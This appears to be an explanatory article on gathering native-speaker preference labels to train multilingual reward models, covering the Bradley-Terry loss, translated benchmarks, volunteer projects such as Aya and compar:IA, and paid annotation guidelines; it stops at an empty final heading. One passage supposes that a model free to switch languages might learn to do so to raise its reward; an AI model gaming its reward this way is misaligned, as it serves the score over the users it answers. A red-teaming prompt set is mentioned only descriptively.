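# Preference labels from native speakers for training reward models in many languages

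## Why do reward models need labels from native speakers?

A reward model is a program that gives a language model's answer a numerical score. Late in training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. The reward model learns from preference labels, which are annotators' judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Most published labels are in English, but the models that learn from them answer people in dozens of languages. Volunteer networks, public websites and paid programmes have therefore begun to collect labels from speakers of other languages.

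The Indonesian prompt *Apa cara terbaik untuk menghancurkan lawan saya dalam catur?* means "What is the best way to destroy my opponent in chess?" One answer recommends better skill and strategy and begins a list of tips. The other declines to advise on hurting or destroying people, "physically or metaphorically", and calls it unethical. An Indonesian reader who picks the tips has produced a preference label. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) includes this pair among items on which a native speaker disagreed with another verdict. The paper's text attributes that verdict to the English original, but its caption attributes it to a reward model.

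### From a choice to a score

To train on such a choice, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Call the tips A and the refusal B, and let r_A and r_B be the scores that the reward model currently gives them. The probability that a reader prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If r_A is 1.2 and r_B is 0.4, the predicted probability that the reader prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The reader did choose A, so the loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the reader had chosen B, the refusal, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction would have been larger. Each training step on this label raises r_A and lowers r_B by adjusting weights that the model also uses for every other text, so one label can affect other prompts and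 perhaps other languages.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* this way. They took a language model with 70 billion parameters and added a layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Their annotators also rated how strong each preference was, from "slightly better" to "much better", and a scaled form of the loss uses these ratings.

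The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the result. Labels that compare Hindi answers only with each other therefore don't determine how Hindi answers in general score against German ones.

Two other kinds of data are often also called "human data" in a language. Instruction data consist of prompts, each with one answer written by a person, which a model learns to imitate. They have no losing answer, so the formula cannot use them. Ratings score a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. Two ratings imply a preference only if they differ, so two answers rated 4 give no preference, even though a reader who had to choose might have had one. Ratings do record how good each answer is, while a preference pair records only which is better, even if both are dreadful. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences by asking annotators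 to rate each answer on five scales, including correctness and overall helpfulness, and then rank the two.

An AI judge, a language model that writes an assessment and then a grade, can also learn from native speakers. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, native speakers first rate both answers to a prompt from 1 to 5. The judge reads the same pair, reasons in writing and grades each answer. It earns 1 point for each grade that matches the human one, half a point for each grade that is one off, and another point if it ranks the two answers in the same order as the annotators. It loses points for missing grades and broken formatting. If the annotators gave 5 and 3, a judge that writes 4 and 3 earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 out of a possible 3, and a judge that writes 3 and 3 earns 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning that led to high totals more frequent,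 though nobody checks the reasoning itself. A judge whose grades are used to train another model is called a generative reward model. Wang and colleagues put its computation at more than a hundred times that of a reward model that only outputs a number.

### Three substitutes

Preference labels from native speakers are scarce, and developers who have none use substitutes. Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets, from 2022 up to their own. Seven contain only English, and the other two are their own and Open Assistant, a volunteer project from 2023. *mR3* (2025), which attempts to train multilingual reward models, describes research on them as still "highly limited".

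Some faults, such as answering in the wrong language, rarely arise in English, so English labels offer few chances to teach a reward model to penalize them. Wang and colleagues told their multilingual annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language. Using English labels alone is still the cheapest option, and a preference for complete and correct answers learned in English may carry over because the underlying language model already handles many languages. Experimental results differ on how much carries over.

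Developers can also machine-translate an English prompt and both answers and keep the English label, which lets them reuse one set of labels in twenty languages. But sometimes the reason for preferring an answer is lost in translation, and the label is no longer valid. One English item asks for two rhymes for "moon" and prefers "Soon, Loon" to "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". The translated words don't rhyme, so there is no longer a reason for the label. Gureja and colleagues removed such items by hand, along with questions about English grammar.

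A strong language model can also do the labelling. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two English datasets from 2023, use labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues object that the labeller's accuracy limits the quality of the data (GPT-4 scored 86.0 per cent on RewardBench, a standard English test) and that GPT-4 favours its own answers. Newer models have weakened the objection about accuracy, at least in English. In other languages, few people check how accurate AI judges are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics and found 650 papers that mention AI judges. Only 33 used them across several languages or in languages with little data, often without adequate human validation. Expert annotators are hard to find in those languages, so AI judges are tempting to use there, but their mistakes go unnoticed.

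Developers also combine these methods. Gureja and colleagues describe Okapi, a 2023 project that translated English instructions, had a model answer them in the target language, translated the answers back into English, and had ChatGPT rank the translated answers. Okapi therefore trained its reward model on rankings that ChatGPT based only on translations.

### What M-RewardBench measured

Gureja and colleagues tested how well reward models work outside English. They started with the 2,985 items in RewardBench, each of which has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. They used Google Translate to translate the items into 23 languages (counting Chinese twice, once for each script), removed the items that translated badly, and kept the English labels for which answer was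 better. This left about 2,870 items in each language.

All of the roughly two dozen models did worse on the translations than on the English original. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3 points on average and 6 at worst. Reward models that output a number lost more than 8 on average and more than 13 at worst.

In their results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 66.0 in Spanish, 64.3 in Hindi and 64.1 in Hebrew when prompted as a judge. URM, a reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8, 72.9 and 64.0. The training raised scores by nearly 14 points in Spanish and about 9 in Hindi, but did not improve the Hebrew score. Poor translation is unlikely to be the explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4 on the same Hebrew items. Reward models learn mainly from English labels, and the most likely explanation is that what they learn transfers to some languages and not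 others, though two models are weak evidence for this.

The translator accounts for some of the overall drop. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by a further 1 to 3 points, but they did not try human translations. They asked native speakers to choose between the answers in a sample of items, and the speakers agreed with the English label on 84 per cent of items in Hindi, 87 in Indonesian and 80 in Spanish. They report that most of the disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors and settled them in conversation with the annotators, after which agreement was 94, 95 and 98 per cent. These later figures probably make the test look better than it is.

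These measurements and the models tested both date from 2024. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports that a newer reward model and a newer judge, both from the Qwen family, beat the original results on the same test. This is progress on the translated items, but it does not by itself show that the gap with English has narrowed.

Consistency across languages is a separate question from accuracy. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five language models the same correct answers in different languages, 25 in all, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. Their coefficient, which corrects for chance and would be 1 for perfect agreement, averaged about 0.3. The coefficient can be low even when verdicts rarely differ, because chance alone produces high agreement when nearly every verdict is "correct". On reading-comprehension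 questions, for example, the multilingual model Aya Expanse accepted 97 per cent of the answers and had a coefficient of 0.30, which implies that two languages yielded the same verdict about 96 per cent of the time. The mathematics results are more worrying. GPT-4o accepted 85 per cent of the answers with a coefficient of 0.24, which implies that the verdicts in any two languages differed on about one answer in five. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

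Two studies from 2026 find that the language of an answer affects how it is judged, but in opposite directions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers side by side, and most favoured an English answer over one in another language, regardless of which was correct. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) scored the M-RewardBench items separately in each language and found higher scores in languages with less data. It describes the items as professional human translations, which does not match the account by Gureja and colleagues. Bradley-Terry training does not prevent such offsets between languages, because it constrains only the difference in score between the two answers in a pair. The offsets do little harm as long as every answer to a prompt is in the same language, but a model that is free to switch languages might learn to do so to increase its reward.

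### What a translated test leaves out

M-RewardBench tests whether a reward model can recognise in Hindi a difference between two answers that somebody labelled in English. Google Translate produced both Hindi answers, so they share its stiffness, and the labels cannot reflect that stiffness because they were made before the translation. The benchmark also cannot show the faults that language models introduce when they write Hindi themselves. For example, it would miss a model that addresses a grieving friend in a cold, official tone only in Hindi.

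Translated data can lack local facts even before labelling, because the prompts don't cover them. Whitehouse and colleagues criticise translated tests for favouring "translationese". They wrote prompts with blanks for the country and the holiday, then had native speakers translate them and fill in the blanks. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. In another, a user staying with a host family during a holiday asks which preparations a guest might help with and what they symbolise. English labels could not settle which of two answers about a particular country is right. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

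Readers react to how a text is written even when its content stays the same. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native speakers of Japanese rated emails by learners lower than versions of the same emails that native writers had rewritten, though the rewriting may also have shifted the register slightly. Six language models, given no information about the writers, also rated the learners' emails lower. Like the human readers, they marked them down most on fluency, but their penalty was smaller overall. Models therefore already respond to style, at least in Japanese, which has a great deal of text to learn from, so the case for native labels has to be that models' sense of style matches readers' only in part. Labels that mark down foreign-sounding prose are useful when a machine wrote it, but a model trained on them might also penalise an immigrant's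 letter if it were used to grade one.

Who can supply these labels depends on what the annotators need to judge. A native speaker grew up with the language, while a fluent speaker may have learned it as an adult, and either may live where people don't use it. Whitehouse and colleagues recruited native speakers from the region of each language variety, meaning a language as used in one place or script, such as Brazilian Portuguese or Hindi in Latin letters. Wang and colleagues required fluency, and 5.6 per cent of their multilingual annotators were in the United States, although English is not among the 13 languages of that subset. Fluency may well be enough for many of their prompts, which users had originally typed into ChatGPT, since a fluent reader can see that an answer is wrong or incomplete. Tone is harder to judge in a language learned late. Even a native speaker may lack local knowledge,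 as someone from Lisbon grew up with Portuguese but may not know what a host in Recife expects of a guest.

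## What have volunteer networks collected, from Aya to public voting sites?

Aya is probably the largest attempt to collect text from unpaid speakers of many languages. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, ran it for a year and accepted any fluent speaker, native or not. In all, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

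These pairs are instruction data. Volunteers also rated the quality of one another's pairs, but the release contains no preference labels. It is still relevant because it documents who volunteers when a project asks speakers of 101 languages for unpaid work, and because a later project took its prompts and added preferences from another source.

### How Aya's volunteers took part

The website worked on both phones and computers. About 46 per cent of users came through a phone browser, which Singh and colleagues attribute to how common phones are in the Global South. At first volunteers had to log in through Discord, a chat service, but people in some countries could not reach Discord or did not use it, so the team added Google login. Volunteers filled in a short form with their country of residence, age range, gender, languages and dialects. They reported their own fluency and chose which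 of their languages to work in.

For each new example, one volunteer wrote a prompt and answer, ideally about the history, literature or customs of the region, another rated and edited the pair, and a third reviewed the edit. The editing queue also held about a million machine-translated pairs from 19 public sources, partly to show newcomers what a prompt and answer look like.

Volunteers earned two points for a new pair and up to three for an edit: one for rating the pair, one for changing the prompt and one for changing the answer. A leaderboard showed daily, weekly and total scores, and volunteers could filter it by language to see how they ranked among fellow speakers.

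Although volunteers earned more points for editing, the Aya release contains 138,844 newly written pairs and only 65,270 edited ones. Of the edited pairs, 43,641 began as volunteers' own writing and only 7,757 came from the million machine translations. The release omits edits that changed fewer than five characters, so volunteers may have read and approved many more translations than it includes. Even so, volunteers seem to prefer writing to correcting machine translations.

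Edits are the closest thing in Aya to preference labels, since an editor who rewrites an answer presumably thinks the new version is better. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) builds preference pairs this way from machine translations that people had corrected, with the corrected text as the winner and the raw translation as the loser. In one of its German examples, the two sentences are identical, so the pair expresses no preference. Aya's five-character threshold would have excluded that pair. In principle, someone could match Aya's edited answers with the originals and obtain tens of thousands of pairs. But Aya's editors could change the prompt as well as the answer, and they were instructed to make answers richer. Edited answers were 25 per cent longer on average, so a reward model trained on such pairs would learn, at least in part, to prefer longer answers.

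### Which languages the volunteers covered

The Aya team set out to cover the 101 languages of mT5, a multilingual model from Google. Of these, 42 were European, 41 Asian, 14 African and 4 Latin American. But Asian languages received 58.8 per cent of contributions and African languages 27.4 per cent, about twice Africa's share of the list. European, Latin American and all other languages received the remaining 13.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how much spare time they have, how they feel about sharing data, and whether they think technology serves their language badly, but they did not test these explanations.

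The Aya Dataset includes only languages with at least 50 contributions. Of the 101 languages on the project's list, 37 had too few, while Wolof was included although it was not on the list. Malagasy has the most prompt-and-answer pairs, 14,597, and Kurdish has the fewest, 79.

Often only a few people did most of the work in a language. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people supplied all the contributions, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. Volunteers had no quota, and the average contributor was active on five days. English had the most annotators, 130, of whom 95 spoke it as a second language, even though the organisers had asked people not to concentrate on English.

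When a language has few contributors, one person's habits can shape much of its data. One contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic in which the "prompt" was a passage of text and the "answer" was its continuation, with no request. Such a habit would hardly show in Malagasy, which had many contributors, but in a language with three it could make up most of what a model learns about how speakers ask for things. Peer ratings, and a quality score that the organisers introduced halfway through, were meant to catch such problems, but reviewers also have to speak the language, and Zulu had only one contributor.

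### Where people judged answers in later Aya work

Cohere For AI trained a model, also named Aya, partly on this dataset. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, started from a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 and trained it on about 203 million examples in 101 languages. The volunteers' pairs made up 199,500 of those, roughly one in a thousand. The rest came from older datasets recast as instructions, machine translation and model-written text. Üstün and colleagues say that the volunteers came from 110 countries and that native speakers wrote the pairs, while Singh and colleagues report 119 countries and fluent speakers.

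The Aya team used human judgment at three points in developing its model, but not to train a reward model. At least two reviewers inspected every template, the reusable wording that turns an older dataset into instructions, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected half of the English templates and 36 per cent of the multilingual ones. People also compared the model's answers with those of mT0x, an earlier recipe extended to the same 101 languages, and preferred Aya's 75 per cent of the time across seven languages. Human experts judged the model's answers to malicious prompts and found 78 to 89 per cent fewer harmful ones after a safety step in training. The comparisons with mT0x are the closest to preference labels, but the team used them to evaluate the model after training. For other comparisons, the team used a language model as the judge.

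Later the same year, Aya researchers paid native speakers to write prompts that try to draw out harmful answers. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes this red-teaming set, which has around 900 prompts in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. It separates global harms, which people recognise as harmful everywhere, from harms that depend on local context. Native speakers are hard to replace for the local harms, since a translator may not recognise a slur or a sectarian provocation. The Hindi annotators typed in Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do online, but the researchers converted the script with Google Translate before running experiments, so they never tested the models on the Hindi as the annotators had typed it. The native speakers supplied only the prompts, so a person or a model still had to decide which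 of two answers was better before the set could be used for training.

In at least one project built on Aya, models chose the preferred answers. *mR3* describes training a language model on 43,468 preference pairs, with prompts that Aya volunteers wrote from scratch and preferences from the project's own reward models. A pair can therefore contain a volunteer's prompt even though no speaker of the language compared the two answers. Pokharel and colleagues list four other efforts from 2024 and 2025 to build multilingual preference data and report that nobody released any of the datasets, so outsiders cannot check how much human judgment they contain.

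The Aya name has since passed to newer models, Aya Expanse and, in 2026, Tiny Aya. At least one independent test of these models uses native speakers' preferences. *I play of the cello* (2026) is named after an English sentence that copies a foreign construction, as French speakers say they play "of" the cello. It checks whether models assign more probability to the native phrasing in pairs where native speakers strongly preferred it. Models trained mainly on English generally favored the native phrasing more strongly in English than in other languages. In Japanese, models struggled to tell native constructions from ones carried over from English.

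### OpenAssistant and Arena

OpenAssistant, a multilingual project from 2023, collected preference labels by asking volunteers to rank several replies to the same message from best to worst. A ranking of four replies gives six preference labels, one for each pair, but they are not independent, because one careless ranking can spoil all six.

The guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) prioritized factual accuracy and helpfulness. Volunteers were told to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings or buried the answer in superfluous detail, and to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing below a correct one but above a wrong one. They were also told to set aside their personal beliefs, so the labels reflect a standard more than personal taste. Üstün and colleagues included a cleaned version of OpenAssistant in Aya's training mixture, among datasets whose licences allow commercial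 use, but they used it only as instruction data, without the rankings.

Public voting sites record visitors' personal preferences. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. By January 2024 the site had more than 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. LMArena (2025), the company behind it, released about 140,000 text conversations with votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. A voter can choose either model, call a tie or reject both answers as bad, but only a choice of one model gives an order that the Bradley-Terry formula can use. The licence is CC-BY-4.0, which requires only attribution, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue page that lists 128,287 items in the release.

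The release spans 126 languages, but *mR3* reports that 52 per cent of the votes are in English, 10 per cent in Polish, 7 per cent in Russian and 5 per cent in Chinese. The other 122 languages share the remaining 26 per cent unevenly, with an average of about 300 votes each. Polish outranks Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, each of which has several times as many speakers, so the shares reflect who has heard of the site rather than how many people use each language. The shares are also based on the language of the conversation, which may not be the voter's own.

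*mR3* filtered the Arena votes further before using them as training data. It kept a vote only if a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached the same verdict as the voter in all three language settings tried, and then dropped the items that a smaller model always got right. That left about 20,400 of 120,000 votes, including 33 across the 21 languages with the least data on the internet and one in Klingon. The first filter surely removes many careless clicks, but it also removes every vote on which a native speaker and the judge disagreed, and a judge could learn something new about the language from some of those.

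Arena visitors can also vote several times in a row, because after each vote the winning answer stays in the conversation and two new models continue from it. About 30 per cent of the votes are such follow-ups, and one session has 118. In a language with that few votes, one person could have cast them all. Earlier answers also affect later votes. Google's Gemini models did worse in follow-up rounds than in first rounds, and the drop was smaller when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model.

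### The French government's voting site

French made up about 1.5 per cent of an earlier open release from Arena. In October 2024 the Ministry of Culture and the French government's digital directorate opened their own site, compar:IA, to collect votes in French. Like Arena, it shows two anonymous answers side by side. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe how they made it easier for the general public to take part. Visitors need no account and only tick a box that allows reuse of their data. The interface avoids technical terms and suggests prompts, though visitors use these in fewer than 6 per cent of queries. Visitors can vote on the whole conversation and react to single messages. After voting, they see which models they compared and an estimate of the energy each answer consumed.

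By 7 February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 preference votes. French made up 89 per cent of the data and English 8.6 per cent, though French speakers presumably typed much of the English. The team has adapted the interface to other European languages, beginning with Danish, and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. In February, Danish still made up only 0.3 per cent of prompts.

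The data are public under the French state's open licence, with two restrictions. The team uses a language model to check every conversation for personal information, and removes about 5 per cent of conversations along with their votes. The licence also doesn't allow training on answers from proprietary models and some open ones, which users may only analyse. Of the 104 models on the site in February, 29 were proprietary. If the site drew its pairs evenly from that list, a developer who respects the terms could train a reward model on at most about half of the votes, because the other pairs would include a proprietary model. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, 8 of the 25 who replied said they used it for training.

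compar:IA is large enough to show what voters respond to. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French votes with a clear winner from the release of July 2026. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a score for each of 116 language models and added terms for differences between the two answers in formatting, length and wording. This separates, as far as the data allow, a voter's liking for bold text from the quality of the models that happen to use a lot of it.

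Two features were associated with winning in nearly every version of the analysis. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 per cent higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary (the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens) had 17 per cent higher odds. If two answers are otherwise equal, these odds correspond to a chance of winning of about 53 per cent for bold text and 54 per cent for vocabulary, instead of 50. Effects of this size can still change a ranking. On the site's public leaderboard in late July, an option that removes the estimated influence of length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

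The study gives little support for treating the preference for bold text as a bias and subtracting it. Good models may organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which does not use votes. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72 and the ranking corrected for formatting at 0.70, a difference well within the noise. They did not run an experiment that changed the formatting and kept the words, which would settle the matter. They did find that the link between bold text and winning was much weaker among people who had exchanged more than one message with the models before voting (3 per cent against 16). Perhaps people who read more care less about bold, or perhaps the visitors who choose to continue differ from those who don't.

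### Votes from particular regions

Preference labels from regional groups are much scarcer. IndoPref, which Vanessa Wiyono and colleagues published in 2025, covers Indonesian. According to *mR3*, its makers wrote or selected 522 prompts by hand in ten fields, from mathematics to creative writing. Human annotators compared the answers of five language models, producing 4,099 labelled pairs. The set is small, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did worse on its native labels than on a translated test. It chose the right answer on 69 per cent of the IndoPref pairs, compared with 85 per cent of the translated items in M-RewardBench. Some of that gap must arise because IndoPref compares answers of similar quality, which people also disagree about.

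*mR3* trains and tests a judge for 72 languages, with IndoPref as the only regional set among its sources. None of the paper's human preference data came from an African or Indian network. Speakers of Asian and African languages have been willing to volunteer, and their languages received most of the volunteers' work in Aya, but Aya's organisers asked them to write and edit answers, not to choose between them.

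### What self-selection does to the labels

Every collection above depends on people who decided to take part. More than two thirds of Aya's registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68 per cent were men. compar:IA has no such information, because collecting it would have required accounts and forms. Termignon and colleagues expect its users to lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. The main fields LMArena lists for its release identify the session and the vote but include nothing about the voter.

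School use also skews the French data. Pix, a national platform for testing digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through it in 2026. Science and education are already the two largest topics, together making up 32 per cent of prompts. Termignon and colleagues argue that the votes reflect spontaneous interest because nobody earns money, badges or a place in a ranking. That argument is weaker for pupils who vote because a lesson requires it.

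The mix of voters can change the size of a measured preference even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 per cent of students prefer answer A to answer B, but only 40 per cent of everyone else does. If the two groups cast equal numbers of votes, A wins 55 per cent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model places A 0.20 above B. If students cast four fifths of the votes, A wins 64 per cent of the time and the gap grows to 0.58, nearly three times as large. A reward model trained on those votes would learn the larger gap and apply it to everyone who writes in French.

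Self-selection also affects which questions visitors ask. Visitors know that their prompts may be published, so they hold back anything confidential, and Termignon and colleagues think that law, health care and office work are thinly covered as a result. Some visitors come to test the models and type short puzzles they would never ask a real assistant. Others may ask more about French culture because the site presents itself as a French project. Labels on such prompts are valid, but they are less useful for learning how a model should answer, for example, a tenant with a dispute.

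Volunteers have one advantage over paid annotators. On Arena and compar:IA, they judge answers to questions they asked themselves, so they know what they wanted. They also don't seem to always click on the same side, since the answer labelled A won 49.9 per cent of the French votes. The sites have no way to check whether voters read both answers to the end.

Statisticians normally correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. That requires knowing who voted, which the two voting sites do not publish. Zilinskas and colleagues could not check whether the same person had voted many times, because the French release has no user identifiers. Aya recorded age, gender and country, but has no preferences to reweight. The compar:IA team is considering optional questions about users, and separate arenas for professions with selected participants, which would give up some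 of the openness that brought in 300,000 visitors. Weighting would not help a language like Zulu in Aya, where one person did all the work and there are no other answers to give more weight.

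## How do paid programmes recruit and instruct native speakers?

An organiser who pays annotators can decide how many labels each language gets, who may give them and what counts as a better answer. NVIDIA and Meta made these decisions very differently. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA collected labels on questions that real users had asked a chatbot. For MENLO, Meta wrote its own questions to test whether an answer reads as if a local had written it.

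### HelpSteer3: questions from real users

Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had published up to April 2023, and kept roughly the same mix of languages. Of the 8,063 pairs, 30.2 per cent (about 2,400) were in Chinese. Korean, French and Spanish made up about 10 per cent each, and Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese and Italian between 5 and 7 per cent each. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian made up a little over 2 per cent each, or about 170 pairs in the case of Indonesian. There were no pairs in Hindi or Arabic.

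Two different models answered each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. All 17 had licences or agreements that allow commercial use. Many prompts came from the middle of a conversation, and the researchers wanted no ChatGPT text in the data, so they had the 17 models rewrite ChatGPT's earlier replies. A user's second message could therefore respond to a reply that was no longer there. The researchers read about a hundred rebuilt conversations and judged that few were unnatural. Annotators saw the rebuilt conversation but judged only the last answer.

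Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and managed NVIDIA's annotators for the general, science and programming parts, and the translation company Translated did so for the multilingual part. Annotators in the science pool needed a relevant degree, those in the programming pool needed work experience as software engineers, and those in the multilingual pool needed language fluency. Of the multilingual annotators, 12.9 per cent were in China, 7.1 in South Korea, 6.0 in Taiwan and 2.1 in Benin, where French is the official language. Wang and colleagues did not separate simplified from traditional Chinese characters when they chose prompts, and they counted Portuguese as one language, so annotators in Portugal may well have judged answers written for Brazilians.

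Annotators first decided whether to skip a pair. They skipped prompts that contained personal data, required programming or asked for unsafe content. They also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even inside a fictional story. This spares annotators from judging advice they are not qualified to check, but it also removes many of the questions whose right answer depends on the country.

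Annotators then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Finally, they compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also reject both answers as invalid. They had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, so people who could not write English could not take part. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

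The guidelines tie the strength of a preference to the helpfulness ratings. Annotators choose "slightly better" for a gap of at most one point, "better" for one or two points, and "much better" for two or more. Correctness is the next most important criterion after helpfulness, followed by clarity. Length and complexity matter only when the answers are otherwise equal. Annotators who consider two answers tied must slightly prefer the shorter one.

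Small grammatical mistakes could also only break a tie, unless they made an answer hard to read. This rule matters little in English, because even weak models make few such mistakes. A small model makes more of them in Polish or Indonesian, but annotators were still supposed to prefer the answer with the better content, even if its mistakes bothered them in every sentence. They could tick a checkbox for awkward phrasing and lower the clarity rating. But the instructions give content more weight than natural phrasing, and a fluent non-native speaker can judge content nearly as well as a native speaker.

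### What an answer in the wrong language loses

Under the clarity scale, annotators had to deduct points from an answer that was not in the language of the prompt. The deduction depended on how much the change of language would hurt the user, and the guidelines state that "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". For a Chinese prompt, an English answer lost 2 points and a Japanese answer lost 4, reducing a perfect 5 to the minimum of 1. Annotators deducted nothing if the user asked for the other language, or if the prompt mixed languages and the answer used one of them. The guidelines also list a Spanish answer to a Portuguese prompt under the lowest clarity rating, although many Portuguese speakers can make out written Spanish.

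The deduction also lowers the helpfulness score, and so affects the preference. Suppose an English answer would deserve a 5 for helpfulness if it were in Chinese, but now gets a 3. It loses to a Chinese answer that deserves a 4 but beats one that deserves a 2. The second comparison trains the reward model to score a good English answer above a poor Chinese one. A Japanese answer of the same quality gets a 1 and loses to both Chinese answers.

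This is sensible for a user who reads English. A Chinese speaker who doesn't would be better off with the poor Chinese answer, since the English answer is no more useful to them than the Japanese one. The people who were sharing ChatGPT conversations in early 2023 probably knew more English than most speakers of their languages. The assumption matters most in languages that models write badly, because the choice will more often be between a good English answer and a poor local one. A model trained on enough such labels could learn to fall back on English.

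### From several scores to one label

Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if any of them rejected both answers. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest together, discarded the pair if those differed by more than 2, and rounded the average to a whole number. For scores of −2, +1, +2 and +2, they would drop the −2 and average the rest to 1.67, giving a label of +2. Scores of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. The researchers released pairs labelled 0 but did not train reward models on them, so this pair would go unused in training even though two of its three annotators preferred the second answer.

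Labels cluster around −2 and +2 in the general, science and programming parts, but around 0 in the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give clear preferences, while Translated's annotators hedged. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which are older and simpler, may have produced answers closer in quality. They did not give the same pairs to both companies, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. If the companies are the cause, the strength of a recorded preference depends partly on which company managed the annotator.

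### MENLO: questions that bring out local style

Whitehouse and colleagues started from the sociolinguist Allan Bell's 1984 argument that people adjust their style to their audience, or to an absent group they would like to belong to. If he is right, the native way to write Hindi depends on the reader. The researchers therefore designed their English templates to make the reader and the setting clear, and native speakers translated the templates and filled them in.

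They divided native-like quality into four parts and wrote separate prompts for each:

- Fluency is command of the language compared with an expert native speaker. One prompt asks what the reader would change about the education system in their country.
- Tone is the voice of the answer. One user writes, "I feel like I've been stuck in neutral for weeks."
- Localised tone is the use of local expressions and sensitivity to local customs.
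- Localised factuality is whether the answer is true, complete and grounded in the place.

Annotators judged each pair on only one of these qualities. Fluency has 1,820 pairs, localised tone 1,815, tone 1,410 and localised factuality 1,378, for a total of 6,423. Each of the 47 language varieties has about 137 pairs. Indonesian therefore has nearly as many pairs as in HelpSteer3, while mainland and Taiwanese Chinese together have about 270, compared with 2,400 in HelpSteer3. The list separates Brazilian from European Portuguese and Mexican from European Spanish, and it counts Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters as separate varieties. Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa.

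The researchers developed the instructions after a pilot in which they themselves rated answers for localised tone in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian and could not agree reliably with one another. They made the prompts more detailed, built an annotation tool and broke each quality into signs that an annotator can look for. For example, a helpful tone requires both following the user's instructions and offering emotional support, and a fair tone requires neither taking sides nor preaching. Agreement improved after these changes.

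For localised factuality, annotators weighed accuracy, relevance to the place, completeness and what the guidelines call the local point of view. For example, an answer gets the lowest rating if it explains to locals what every local knows. An answer can earn a 5 only if even a local would learn something from it, such as how a custom varies between regions.

This rubric fits some of the prompts poorly. In the prompt about a holiday with a host family, the user is a guest who needs the basics explained, but an annotator who grew up there may find that explanation patronising. The annotator has to judge as either the guest or the host, and two careful people could choose differently. Whitehouse and colleagues concede a related weakness in their templated prompts, which capture how people ask questions in each language less well than independently written prompts would. They chose templates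 to cover every language in the same way, and put their effort into having native speakers judge the answers.

Like the translators, annotators had to be native speakers from the region of the variety. They also had to pass a screening test. Each annotator saw two answers in random order and rated each from 1 to 5. The answers were written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, some with web search. At least three people rated every pair. The 81,014 annotations average 12.6 per pair, or about six people per pair if each rating of a single answer counts as one annotation.

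### Pariksha and IndoPref: questions written in the language

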